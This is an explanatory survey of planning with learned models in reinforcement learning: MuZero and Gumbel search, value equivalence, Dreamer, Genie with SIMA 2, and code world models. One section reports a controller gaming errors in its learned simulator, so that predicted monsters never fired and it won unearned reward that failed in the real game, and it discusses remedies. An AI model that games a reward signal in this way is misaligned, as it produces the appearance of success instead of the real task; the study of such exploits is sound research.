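The benefit of searching more after training depends on the game. In Atari, a fully trained MuZero played well with a single simulation, choosing moves from the network's policy alone. Its scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations and then levelled off. In Go, play kept improving up to ten seconds of search per move, about a hundred times as long as the searches in training, and matched a search that used a perfect simulator. A policy network can apparently learn most of what search finds in a typical Atari game, but Go still requires search.

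*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* extends this comparison to more environments, including simulated robot control, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 9 × 9 Go. It separates three uses of MuZero's search: computing training targets, choosing moves during training and choosing moves after training. Search helped most with the first two. For many tasks, its main benefit is therefore a better network, which can later play well with little or no search.

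### Learning with very few simulations

Every training move requires a search, so smaller searches would greatly reduce the computation needed for training. But Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* that AlphaZero's search can fail to improve the policy when it does not visit every action at the root. With three moves and only two simulations, for example, at least one move gets no visits. Since the training target is the share of visits, that move's target is zero. If it was the best move, training makes the network worse.

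Their method, available as Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero, changes how the search picks actions at the root. It adds a random number, drawn from what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each action's probability and keeps the actions with the highest sums. This is equivalent to drawing several different actions at random according to the network's policy. The search then evaluates these candidates. *MiniZero* (2023), a comparison of AlphaZero, MuZero and their Gumbel versions, gives the rule for the final choice as the action with the highest

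G(a) + log P(a) + σ(q(a))

where G is the random number, q is the value that the search found, and σ is any function that increases with q.

For example, suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the random numbers are 0.1, 0.9 and 1.2. The sums of G and log P are −0.59, −0.30 and −0.41, so with two simulations the search evaluates B and C, which have the highest sums. Suppose it finds values of 0.4 for B and 0.7 for C, and σ doubles them. Adding these to the sums gives 0.50 for B and 0.99 for C, so the search plays C.

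Without the last term it would have played B, and a choice made that way is an ordinary random draw from the network's policy. The last term can replace the draw only with a candidate of higher value. If the values are correct, the chosen move is therefore at least as good on average as one drawn from the policy, even with two simulations. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a guarantee as unusual among variants of Monte Carlo tree search, many of which are mainly rules of thumb.

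With more simulations, the search removes weak candidates in stages. It might run two simulations for each of four candidates, drop the worse half, and run another eight on the remaining two. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026), which uses Gumbel AlphaZero to measure how hard different versions of a puzzle are, explains that the training targets depend on estimated values instead of visits. An action the search didn't try gets an estimate from the value network, so its target doesn't automatically fall to zero.

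Danihelka and colleagues reported that the new versions matched the best results in Go, chess and Atari, and did significantly better than earlier versions when using few simulations. The clearest example is the tile-sliding game 2048, for which *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) combined the method with Stochastic MuZero, the version of MuZero for games with chance events. With two simulations per move, the combination learned well, while Stochastic MuZero alone apparently could not learn at all.

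*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) uses Gumbel AlphaZero for its experiments in chess and 9 × 9 Go, and *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) adapts the search to tasks with infinitely many possible actions by sampling a small set of them to compare. The second paper lists reliable value estimates among the assumptions behind the guarantee. In MuZero, those estimates come from the learned model, so the search can select a worse move if the model overestimates the value of the positions that follow.

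## What the learned model contains and where it goes wrong

MuZero plays chess and Go at least as well as a program given the exact rules, but this does not show that it has learned those rules. Its model is trained only to predict rewards, values and policies, and it can get these right while being wrong about much else in the game.

### What a value-equivalent model has to get right

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea an exact form. It starts from a calculation that looks one step ahead:

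T(s) = average of [ r + γ v(s′) ]

Here s is a situation, r is the reward for the next action, s′ is the situation that follows, γ is the discount, and v is any function that gives each situation a number. The average covers the actions a policy might choose and their possible results. A model is *value equivalent* to the environment for a set of policies and a set of functions v if the calculation gives the same answer with the model as with the true rules for every policy and function in those sets.

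As an example, a robot moves along a corridor of three squares, A, B and C. It starts in A, where it can walk right or press a button. Reaching C ends the episode with a reward of 1, or 10 if the robot has pressed the button. A lamp on the ceiling changes colour at random and affects nothing. So far, the robot has always walked straight to C. With a discount of 0.9, the value of A under this policy is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

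A model that has no lamp, and in which pressing the button only wastes a turn, still predicts every reward correctly for the policy of walking straight to C. Leaving out the lamp does no harm whatever the robot does, but leaving out the button's effect makes the model undervalue pressing it first. That is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, while the model predicts 0.81. A search in this model would therefore choose to walk right, and the robot would never discover the mistake.

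Grimm and colleagues proved that fewer models qualify as the sets of policies and functions grow, and that only the true model is left once the sets include all policies and all functions. One of those functions could be 1 when the lamp is red and 0 otherwise, so the model would have to predict how often the lamp turns red. A single policy leaves much of the model undetermined, however many functions are included, because it does not reveal the effect of every action.

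In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) proposed a looser standard, which requires only that each policy in the set have the same value in the model as in the environment. The robot doesn't need to predict the lamp, so a model without it meets this standard even if the set contains all policies. They proved that a policy that is optimal in a model that meets this standard is also optimal in the environment, provided that the set includes every deterministic policy (one that always chooses the same action in the same situation).

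Even a model that passes this demanding test can have the wrong rules. In a small grid world with four rooms, Grimm and colleagues produced a model with many diagonal steps, which the environment does not allow. The model still gave every policy its correct value because its errors cancelled out.

MuZero's training guarantees much less. Grimm and colleagues showed that reducing a simplified version of its loss also reduces the model's error for one policy, the one currently generating the games. This result assumes that errors in the value estimates are not too concentrated in a few situations. If the best policy is a different one, the model may undervalue it, as in the corridor. The researchers therefore stored some of MuZero's past policies and also trained the model on those policies' values. This slightly improved the median score over 57 Atari games.

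### Errors on unfamiliar actions

A neural network may still generalise to policies that its training does not cover. He, Moerland and colleagues measured how well MuZero's network does this in *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023). They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, and 30 on Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land. They also report 20 agents for the Atari game Breakout, although their table of settings lists only ten random seeds.

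For each test, they took a real situation and a sequence of h actions, and compared the discounted rewards from the environment with those that the model predicted:

error = | Σ γᵏrₖ − Σ γᵏr̂ₖ |, summed over k = 0, …, h − 1

Here r is the real reward and r̂ the predicted one. Cart Pole, for example, gives one point for each step the pole stays up. If the pole falls after six of ten actions but the model predicts all ten points, the error is about 3.9 with the researchers' discount of 0.997. To evaluate a whole policy, they averaged the difference over the action sequences that the policy would produce. The measure leaves out MuZero's value estimates, so it tests only the learned model's reward predictions.

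The researchers first evaluated each agent's own policy over as many steps as in training, up to ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. Errors were close to zero for short sequences and grew steadily with length. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced their training data.

They then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four actions in the other two games, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three games, the model's error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agents' choices became more predictable and their games less varied.

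Many of those sequences are ones no sensible player would choose, so poor predictions for them might not matter. A further test used good policies instead. The researchers saved each agent at several points in training and used the model from one point to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. This limits how much an agent can improve by searching, because the search may fail to identify a better policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

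He and colleagues also let the agents search without guidance, giving all actions equal priors and replacing the value network's estimates with the results of random play inside the model. In Cart Pole, this search worked to some degree but did much worse than the same search with the true simulator. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. When they restored the usual priors, search outperformed the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than with the true simulator. In Breakout, it never outperformed the network.

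Besides saving time, the priors evidently make the search more accurate. The network learns them from the agent's past choices, so they steer the search towards actions that are common in the training data, where the model is more accurate. In Cart Pole, the researchers confirmed that the model made smaller errors along paths searched with the learned priors than along paths searched with equal priors. Favouring common actions also makes it harder for the search to find a good move that the agent has rarely tried.

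These errors are probably not the same size in DeepMind's systems. The hidden state had only 8 numbers in Cart Pole and 10 in Lunar Lander, compared with thousands in the original MuZero. He and colleagues also caution that their conclusions may not apply to systems with additional training terms, such as EfficientZero. The link between familiarity and accuracy is more likely to hold in larger systems, because they too learn only from the actions they took.

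### Boards recovered from hidden states

Reward errors show that a model is wrong but not what it predicts instead. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues added a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a board or screen image. They trained MuZero with it on 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row on a 15 × 15 board), Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong.

The decoder was trained together with the rest of the network, so training favored hidden states that stored the whole board, unlike in ordinary MuZero. The decoded pictures show what a hidden state can contain, but they don't prove that DeepMind's version contained the same. Adding the decoder did not consistently make play stronger or weaker, so MuZero evidently does not need a complete picture of the board to play well.

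The decoded boards were accurate for positions like those in the agents' latest games. Some stones were blurred or misplaced for positions from the start of training, which no longer came up in the final network's games. The Atari images had the right outlines but often lacked small moving objects, including the ball in Breakout.

The researchers then ran the dynamics network forward without new observations. In the board games, the pictures stayed clear for a few moves and were blurred after 20. Even so, when the network started from the opening position and received only the moves, its predicted boards roughly followed the real game to the end. In the Atari games, predictions matched the real screens over five steps, the number used in training, but not over long stretches.

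They also decoded the positions inside a Gomoku search. The decoded boards were accurate for legal continuations but blurred when the search placed stones on occupied points or continued after one side had won. In one line, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the predicted value still favoured Black. Schrittwieser and colleagues had designed the training to keep values accurate past the end of a game, and here they stayed accurate for about ten moves.

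Guei and colleagues suggest that MuZero plays well despite these errors because its search averages many value estimates. In Go, the average over a line of predicted positions was much more accurate than the estimate for a single position, apparently because estimates that were too high offset others that were too low. In Gomoku, the error stopped growing at around 0.2, on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1. They also argue mathematically that a search still finds the best move in the long run if the average error for each move shrinks to zero. But this condition comes from their measurements, and it would fail if the model consistently overrated a particular kind of move.

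### Replacing the model with a perfect simulator

The strongest evidence for MuZero's model is the Go experiment by Schrittwieser and colleagues, in which it matched AlphaZero's perfect simulator even in searches about a hundred times as long as those in training. Such searches look many more moves ahead than the five steps on which MuZero trained. In Guei and colleagues' much smaller Go and Gomoku programs, searches looked an average of about 15 moves ahead with 400 simulations, and about 30 with more than 10,000.

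The experiment compared two separately trained programs, each with its own policy and value estimates. It shows that learning the model did not make MuZero as a whole weaker, but a better value network could have made up for errors in the model. Longer searches helped far less in Atari. The team suspected that the model was less accurate there, but did not test this by replacing the model with a simulator.

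In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) let trained MuZero agents search with either the learned model or the real simulator on seven tasks, including Ms. Pac-Man, Sokoban and simulated robot control. With the learned model, a search of 625 simulations scored 4.7 percentage points lower than the standard search, which used 50 or fewer. With the simulator, larger searches scored only about 2 points higher than the standard one. These figures are medians, and the Ms. Pac-Man score more than doubled with the simulator. But the simulator also contained information that the screen does not show, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

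Errors in the model therefore do some damage in long searches, but correcting them all usually brings little benefit. Another experiment suggests that the value network is part of the reason. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of its prior, performance collapsed even with the perfect simulator. The value estimates were apparently unreliable for positions that follow unlikely moves, as He and colleagues later found for the model's rewards. The priors reduce the effect of both kinds of error by steering MuZero's search away from such moves.

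Hamrick and colleagues also measured how much each use of search contributes on eight tasks, including 9 × 9 Go. On their scale, an untrained network scores 0% and the full MuZero scores 100%.

| What the agent used search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond one step of look-ahead in training | 46.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing moves during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
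| Both of these, and choosing moves after training | 100% |

Search helps MuZero most during training, when it starts from situations in the agent's current games and doesn't require long predictions. Agents whose training searches looked only two steps ahead still learned to play reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. MuZero can therefore gain a great deal from a model that is accurate only for the next few steps of familiar play.

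### New levels and new tasks

Someone who knows the rules of a maze game can apply them in a new maze. Hamrick and colleagues tested whether agents could do the same by training them on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in Minipacman, a simplified Ms. Pac-Man, and then giving them new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores fell sharply. Search with a perfect simulator helped more, especially when an agent had trained on few mazes. Even then, the agents did far worse than agents trained directly on the new mazes, because their policy and value networks did not generalise well enough to guide the search.

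Richer training improves this. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on 500 levels of each game in Procgen, a set of 16 video games that can generate any number of levels, and tested it on other levels. MuZero did better than a version with the same network but no model or search. After 30 million frames, it also exceeded the best earlier methods, which had used 200 million.

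Adding self-supervised prediction, in which the network also learns from the observations themselves, raised scores on new levels and reduced the number of training levels needed for good performance. One version reconstructed the image, another predicted its own future hidden states, and a third learned to tell which later frames could follow from the current one.

Another experiment used Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm trains on 45 tasks and then faces new ones with the same physics but different rewards. The extra predictions helped less here than on new Procgen levels. This is surprising because a value-equivalent model can leave out whatever its reward doesn't depend on, so the extra predictions might be expected to help most when the reward changes. One possible reason, suggested by the Minipacman results, is that a better model is of limited use while the policy and value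 networks are still suited to the old tasks.

### In what sense MuZero has learned the rules

In Gomoku, players take turns placing a stone on an empty point, and the first to get five in a row wins. These rules apply to every position, including ones no player would reach, and they are as reliable after 50 moves as after one.

MuZero's model predicts well what a plausible move will lead to in positions like those from its own recent games, and in Go and Gomoku it can continue doing so for many moves. Its predictions get worse for unlikely actions, over long sequences and in unfamiliar situations. If "learned the rules" means being able to predict the consequences of sensible play, MuZero has learned the rules of Go. The experiments do not support the stronger claim that it has a general statement of the rules, and Grimm and colleagues' grid world shows that good play would not be evidence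 that it does.

The difference matters in practice when a rule changes. If three in a row now lost at noughts and crosses instead of winning, a person who knew the old rule could edit it and start planning immediately. MuZero has no separate rule to edit, because it stores its knowledge of the game in weights that also encode its policy and values, so it would have to learn the change from new games.

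## Learning from recordings and practising inside a predicted world

MuZero uses its learned model to search before every move. The other main design trains a model to predict future observations, or a compressed form of them, and the policy then plays imagined episodes inside that model and learns from the predicted rewards. A network can learn to predict video no matter who was playing, so this design can also learn from passive observation.

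### Dodging fireballs in a predicted game

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) tried this on a scene from the shooting game Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs at the player, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. An average score above 750 counts as solving the task.

The first step was to record an agent playing at random. One network learned to compress each screen image into 64 numbers from which it could redraw the image. A second network, with a memory, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. A controller with only 1,088 adjustable numbers chose the actions. It practised entirely inside the second network's predictions, using an evolutionary method that tries many controllers and builds on those that survive longest. In the real game, which it had never played,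 the best controller survived for 1,092 steps on average.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits this work as the first to make such practice succeed at scale from pixels, although Schmidhuber had proposed pairing a controller with a model in 1990. The original version of the paper, *World Models* (2018), reports that the model stopped the player from walking through the walls on either side. The model had learned this rule from recordings of random play, without anyone programming it in.

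### One round of Dreamer

Ha and Schmidhuber trained their three parts one after another. Dreamer, a series of systems that began in 2019, trains the compression and the prediction together. In versions up to Dreamer 3, each round has four steps.

*Encode.* Dreamer represents a situation in two parts. One is a memory h, which summarises what has happened so far, and the other is a set of numbers z, which Dreamer draws at random from learned probabilities. As *DreamTest* (2026) explains, Dreamer computes these probabilities in two ways. The *posterior* uses the current observation, while the *prior* has to manage without it:

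posterior: z ~ q(z | h, observation)

prior: z ~ p(z | h)

*Predict.* Training adjusts the network so that h and z together are enough to reconstruct the observation and predict the reward, and so that the prior comes close to the posterior. Suppose a monster steps left or right at random. The prior should give each direction 50%, while the posterior, which also uses the new image, gives 100% to the direction the monster took. The standard measure of the gap between them is then ln(1 / 0.5), or about 0.69. If the monster always stepped left, the prior could give left 100%, and the gap would fall to zero. Dreamer can therefore represent chance events, unlike the original MuZero, which predicts a single next state.

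Dreamer then imagines a sequence of steps, starting from a situation in its stored experience. At each step, the policy picks an action, and the model updates the memory h, samples the next z from the prior, and predicts a reward. It doesn't have to generate images, because the policy works directly from h and z.

*Update the policy.* Dreamer scores each imagined step by working backwards from the end of the sequence:

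Rₜ = rₜ + γ [ (1 − λ) vₜ₊₁ + λ Rₜ₊₁ ]

Here r is the predicted reward, v is a value network's estimate, γ is the discount, and λ sets how much weight the imagined sequence gets relative to the value network. Suppose γ is 0.9 and λ is 0.5, and two imagined steps bring rewards of 0 and 1. The value network's estimate is 0.6 for the situation after the first step and 0.5 for the one after the second. The second step scores 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45, and the first scores 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.45), or about 0.92. If the value network's estimate for the starting situation was 0.7, the first action did better than estimated, and training makes it more likely.

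Dreamer then plays in the real environment with the improved policy, stores what happens, and starts the next round. It does not search before it acts, so all its planning takes place during training.

### A different training signal from MuZero's

Unlike MuZero's network, Dreamer's is trained to reconstruct the screen. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced Dreamer 3, tested how much this matters by preventing one kind of error at a time from shaping the network's representation of the game. Dreamer depended mainly on the errors from reconstructing observations, and less on those from predicting rewards and values.

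Like EfficientZero's extra loss term, this signal is available even when the score never changes. Learning from images also doesn't require a defined task, so engineers can train the model before choosing a reward and reuse it when the reward changes. This is harder with a value-equivalent model.

The drawback is that training treats all detail alike, so a network can predict nearly every pixel and still leave out the few that matter. Ha and Schmidhuber's compression network reproduced the brick pattern on Doom's walls, but in a car-racing game it failed to reproduce the road tiles, even though the score depends on driving over them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* therefore separates the loss used to train a model from the model's error, which it judges by the effect on planning.

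Dreamer 3 nevertheless learned to find diamonds in Minecraft, a game of mining and building in which every episode takes place in a new, randomly generated world. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to find one, because they first have to make a series of tools. Every Dreamer 3 agent the researchers trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, without human data. But the agents learned by acting in the game and seeing what followed.

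### Dreamer 4 and the recordings it learned from

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a system that learned Minecraft from a fixed set of recordings and entered the real game only for its final test.

The recordings come from OpenAI, which paid contractors to play. They contain 2,541 hours of human play, with the players' mouse and keyboard actions recorded throughout, and 90% of them went into training. The data also include markers for events such as picking up an item, which Hafner and colleagues turned into rewards for 20 tasks. Dreamer 4 therefore had actions and event markers to learn from as well as video, all from human play.

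Training had three phases. In the first, the world model learned to predict the video from the actions. In the second, the researchers added a policy that imitates the players and a network that predicts the rewards. In the third, the policy practised inside the world model, starting each imagined episode from a moment in the recordings. The researchers kept the world model fixed during this phase and updated only the policy and the value network.

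They then ran 1,000 test episodes of 60 minutes each:

| Item obtained | OpenAI's agent (VPT) | Imitation from scratch | Imitation built on the world model | Dreamer 4, after imagined practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3% | 97.3% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0% | 53.8% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 0.1% | 4.3% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0% | 0.6% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

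The agent found a diamond in only seven of every thousand episodes, but the task takes a human player about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and no earlier agent had done it without practising in the game. The successful episodes took 20.7 minutes on average, close to an experienced player's time.

Imagined practice helped most with the hardest items and hardly at all with the easy ones. For the iron pickaxe, though, the larger gain came before any imagined practice, when learning to predict the video gave the imitating policy a much better representation of the game, which raised its success rate from 0.6% to 16.9%. During the test, the researchers also gave the agent an overall plan of 25 written instructions, from collecting logs to mining diamonds, so it didn't have to work out that iron comes before diamonds.

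To check the model itself, Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside it. The person could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in Oasis, the best earlier model of Minecraft they tested. Oasis tended to add large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model, however, uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

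### Recovering actions from plain video

Most video on the internet comes without a record of anyone's key presses. In a separate experiment, Hafner and colleagues measured how many hours of recorded actions a world model needs. They trained on all the video but supplied the actions for only part of it, then compared 16 predicted frames, less than a second of play, with the real ones. They scored the predictions on a scale from 0%, for a model trained with no actions, to 100%, for a model trained with all of them. With 10 hours of actions, the model scored 53% on one measure of image accuracy and 75% on another. With 100 hours, it scored 85% and 100%. The experiment tested only these short predictions, and the agent that found diamonds had the actions for all its recordings.

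OpenAI had earlier trained a network on the contractors' play to infer which keys a player had pressed, then used it to label 270,000 hours of YouTube videos. A more radical approach uses no labels and has a network learn its own set of actions, called *latent actions*.

*VideoWorld* (2025) describes the common method, which uses two networks. An *inverse model* takes a frame and the next one, and outputs a code. A *forward model* takes the first frame and the code, and predicts the second frame. Suppose a character stands on a ledge, and in the next frame he is to the left, to the right or in the air. The first frame alone is not enough to predict which. If the inverse model is limited to a few codes, it cannot encode the whole second frame, and the predictions improve most if it uses one code for each of the three movements. A person can then pick a code instead of pressing a key, and the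 forward model draws the result.

*Genie* (2024) applied this to unlabelled internet videos with an 11-billion-parameter model. The model can turn a photograph or sketch into a scene that a person controls frame by frame. Its codes can also label the behaviour in new videos so that an agent can learn to imitate that behaviour.

A code stands for whatever changed unpredictably between two frames, which may not be something the player did. Stochastic MuZero uses similar codes for dice rolls. If an enemy in a video jumps at random, a code may come to mean "the enemy jumps", and an agent practising in the model could choose that event even though it will never control it in the real game. The codes also don't correspond to buttons, so to play the real game, an agent still needs some recordings with real actions to link codes to buttons.

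### What watching cannot settle

In a hypothetical game, the player carries a torch past a barrel on the way to an exit. In a thousand recordings, nobody touches the barrel with the torch. Touching it has no effect under rule set A, but under rule set B the barrel explodes and opens a shortcut.

The recordings fit both rule sets equally well. If a learner starts out thinking A and B equally likely, the usual rule for weighing evidence gives

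odds of A to B = 1 × P(recordings | A) / P(recordings | B) = 1 × 1 = 1

after a thousand recordings, and the same after a million. A single attempt would settle the matter. The players' behaviour may contain a hint, since people avoid dangerous barrels, but they also ignore useless ones. A neural network trained on the recordings doesn't stay undecided, either. It will predict something if a policy holds the torch to the barrel, and nothing in its training has ever corrected that prediction.

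Recordings can also mislead about actions that players took often, because players had reasons for taking them. Suppose a trap fires an arrow half the time and clicks just before it fires, but the recordings have no sound. In 100 recorded encounters, players jump 45 of the 50 times the trap fires and 5 of the 50 times it doesn't. An arrow therefore accompanies 90% of the jumps but only 10% of the times players stay on the ground. A model that learns these frequencies predicts that staying on the ground mostly prevents arrows. A policy that practises in this model will learn never to jump, and the real trap will hit it half the time.

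Researchers call this *causal confusion*, and Hafner and colleagues took two precautions against it. They gave the current task to Dreamer 4's policy but not to its world model, which could otherwise learn to predict diamonds simply because the task was to find some. They also trained the world model on a uniform sample of the recordings, while the policy imitated clips in which players completed a task. A world model trained only on successful clips would tend to predict success whatever the policy did. Neither precaution would help with the silent trap, because the data don't contain the missing information.

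These limits matter less when the rules are regular. Minecraft has two regions, the Nether and the End, that look quite unlike its ordinary landscape. Hafner and colleagues trained a model on video of all three but supplied actions only for the ordinary landscape. In the other two regions, the model still achieved 76% and 80% of the possible gain on the two measures of image accuracy. It applied what it had learned about the controls in the ordinary landscape, which worked because the controls are the same everywhere in Minecraft. If the Nether had reversed left and right, the model would not have learned this from the videos without actions.

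It also matters whose play is recorded. Random play was enough to learn the Doom scene, but Ha and Schmidhuber point out that in harder environments an agent must learn to reach some parts before it can observe them. Expert recordings cover those parts but leave out most of the mistakes. For a test with a robot arm, Hafner and colleagues used 180 hours of recordings that included both failures and successes. People could then make the imagined arm do things that differed from the recordings, such as flipping over a bowl.

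### Worlds generated on request

Whereas the models of Doom and Minecraft each imitate one existing game, Genie's successors generate new places, which their developers present as training grounds for agents. Genie 2 makes a playable 3D scene from a single image (Google DeepMind, 2024). Genie 3, announced in August 2025, works from a text description and responds in real time, at 24 frames per second (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, *Genie 3*, 2025). It can draw on what it showed up to a minute earlier, so a tree usually looks the same when the viewer turns back to it. An agent can take only a few actions, mostly moving around. Google opened a prototype to paying subscribers in the United States in January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, *Project Genie*, 2026).

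Genie 4 followed on 27 October 2026. It adds sound and speech, and users can change the weather or add characters by typing while the simulation runs. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reports that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3. It also mentions a rival released earlier in the year, GWM Worlds 2 from the video company Runway. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* lists remaining problems, including objects that shift or drift over time and a limit of a few minutes per session. It describes training agents as a future application but gives no results for it.

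Such results exist for Genie 3. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent built on Gemini, Google's language model. The agent receives video of a 3D world and instructions in words, and outputs text that a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. It learned this mainly from recordings of people playing video games, mixed with some of Gemini's original training data to preserve its language and reasoning abilities.

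The team then let SIMA 2 practise in worlds that Genie 3 generated. These worlds have no score, so a Gemini model proposed tasks and another model rated the attempts. After training on its own rated attempts, SIMA 2 did better on the tasks it had practised and on most of the new tasks in natural scenes. No human demonstrated these tasks, but SIMA 2 had already learned from human play, and the models that generated the worlds, set the tasks and rated the attempts had also learned from human data. The scores measure success inside Genie's worlds, so they don't show whether the new skills would work in a real forest. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* warns that an agent trained on inaccurate physics may learn to solve problems that exist only in the simulation.

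### How a policy exploits the model it practises in

Ha and Schmidhuber had already run into this problem in 2018. In their first experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the predicted monsters from firing. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that made the fireball vanish, but neither tactic worked in the real game.

Training a policy is a search for whatever brings the most predicted reward. If the model overestimates the reward for one of a thousand ways of playing, training is likely to select that one. The errors that raise predicted reward the most tend to occur in unfamiliar situations, where the model had little data, and nothing inside the model distinguishes reward predicted in error from reward earned by skill. The controller could exploit these errors more easily because it received the model's internal memory as an input, which Ha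 and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine.

Their remedy was to make the predicted game less predictable. The model gives probabilities for what comes next, and a setting called the temperature controls how much randomness goes into drawing from them. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one in the real game:

| Temperature | Steps survived in the predicted game | Steps survived in the real game |
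|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the predicted monsters never fired, and the controller got almost the highest possible score without learning to dodge. In the real game it did slightly worse than random play, which survives for 210 steps. Raising the temperature added randomness and made the model's errors harder to exploit, because a trick that depends on an exact sequence of events stops working when the events vary. Too much randomness made the predicted game too hard to learn from. The right amount has to be found by testing in the real game, and the results varied widely between episodes, by about 550 steps either way at the best setting.

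Another remedy is to go back to the real environment, as Dreamer 3 and MuZero do in every round. When a policy exploits an error in the model, it fails in the real game, the failure enters the training data, and the next version of the model predicts it correctly. Ha and Schmidhuber expected that any complicated task would require collecting data repeatedly in this way.

Dreamer 4 had to do without this correction, so Hafner and colleagues tried to keep its policy in situations that the model predicts well. During imagined practice, they penalised the policy more the further it moved from the one that imitates the human players. Like the priors in MuZero's search, this penalty also discourages unusual moves that are better.

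Hafner and colleagues also tried to stop small errors from building up over Dreamer 4's long imagined episodes. The model adds a little noise to its own earlier frames before predicting the next one, which makes it less sensitive to flaws in them. It also predicts each new frame's compressed form directly, whereas similar models predict the direction from a noisy version to a clean one. Together with a matching change to the loss, this cut a standard measure of the distance between generated and real video from 329 to 151. They still list small amounts of corrective practice in the real game as one of the next steps.

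## Inferring rules as readable programs

A language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text, can write the rules of a game as a program, called a *code world model*. A person can read and edit these rules, unlike the weights of MuZero or Dreamer.

The language model can take the rules for such a program from its instructions or training data, or infer them from what happens in the game. Only the inferred rules are learned from observation, and the first successful systems relied mainly on instructions.

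### How a language model writes a game

In 2024, Tang, Key and Ellis presented WorldCoder, which writes a Python model of its environment from its own experience and corrects the program when a prediction is wrong. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to two-player games, including games with dice and hidden cards.

The system first plays five games with random moves and records every state, legal move and reward. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then writes Python functions based on these records and the written rules. For noughts and crosses, one function would list the empty cells, another would place a mark and pass the turn, and others would report whether the game is over and what each player scores. The program treats dice rolls and card deals as moves by an extra player called chance.

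The system then turns every recorded move into tests. If a recording shows that picking cell 5 put a cross there, the program has to produce the same board from the same starting position. The share of tests it passes is its *transition accuracy*. When a test fails, Gemini receives the error message and writes a corrected version. The system keeps earlier versions and, for the next repair, tends to pick one that is already accurate or has had few repairs. It stops when a version passes every test or the budget of calls to Gemini runs out.

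Some tests don't need recordings. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that an unfinished game offers at least one legal move. A program can pass both checks and still have the wrong rules, so they also had a stronger language model write roughly five short test scenarios for each game from its description. They used the test results as a reward to train a small language model, which became better at writing valid game programs, although games with hidden information remained difficult.

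Lehrach and colleagues' system chooses its moves by running a Monte Carlo tree search inside the finished program, with 1,000 simulations per move. Unlike AlphaZero, it has no trained network to suggest moves or evaluate positions. It evaluates a new position by playing ten random games from it, or by using a scoring function that Gemini also wrote. The recordings don't give the correct value of a position, so the system can't test scoring functions against them as it does the rules. Instead, it enters several scoring functions in a tournament and keeps the winner.

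In a card game, the search has to start from a complete situation, including the opponent's cards, so Gemini writes another function that guesses a sequence of deals and moves consistent with what the player has seen. The system runs each guess through the program and checks that the player would have seen the same things. This works even if the recordings never reveal the hidden cards, but the resulting functions are less accurate. In a bargaining game, they passed 67% of the tests on new games, compared with 100% when the recordings revealed everything.

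### Ten games against Gemini

Lehrach and colleagues tested the system on ten games, four of which they had created so that the games could not be in Gemini's training data. The main opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its moves directly, given the same written rules and sample games. The system with the program did at least as well as this opponent in every game except Hand of War, one of the new card games.

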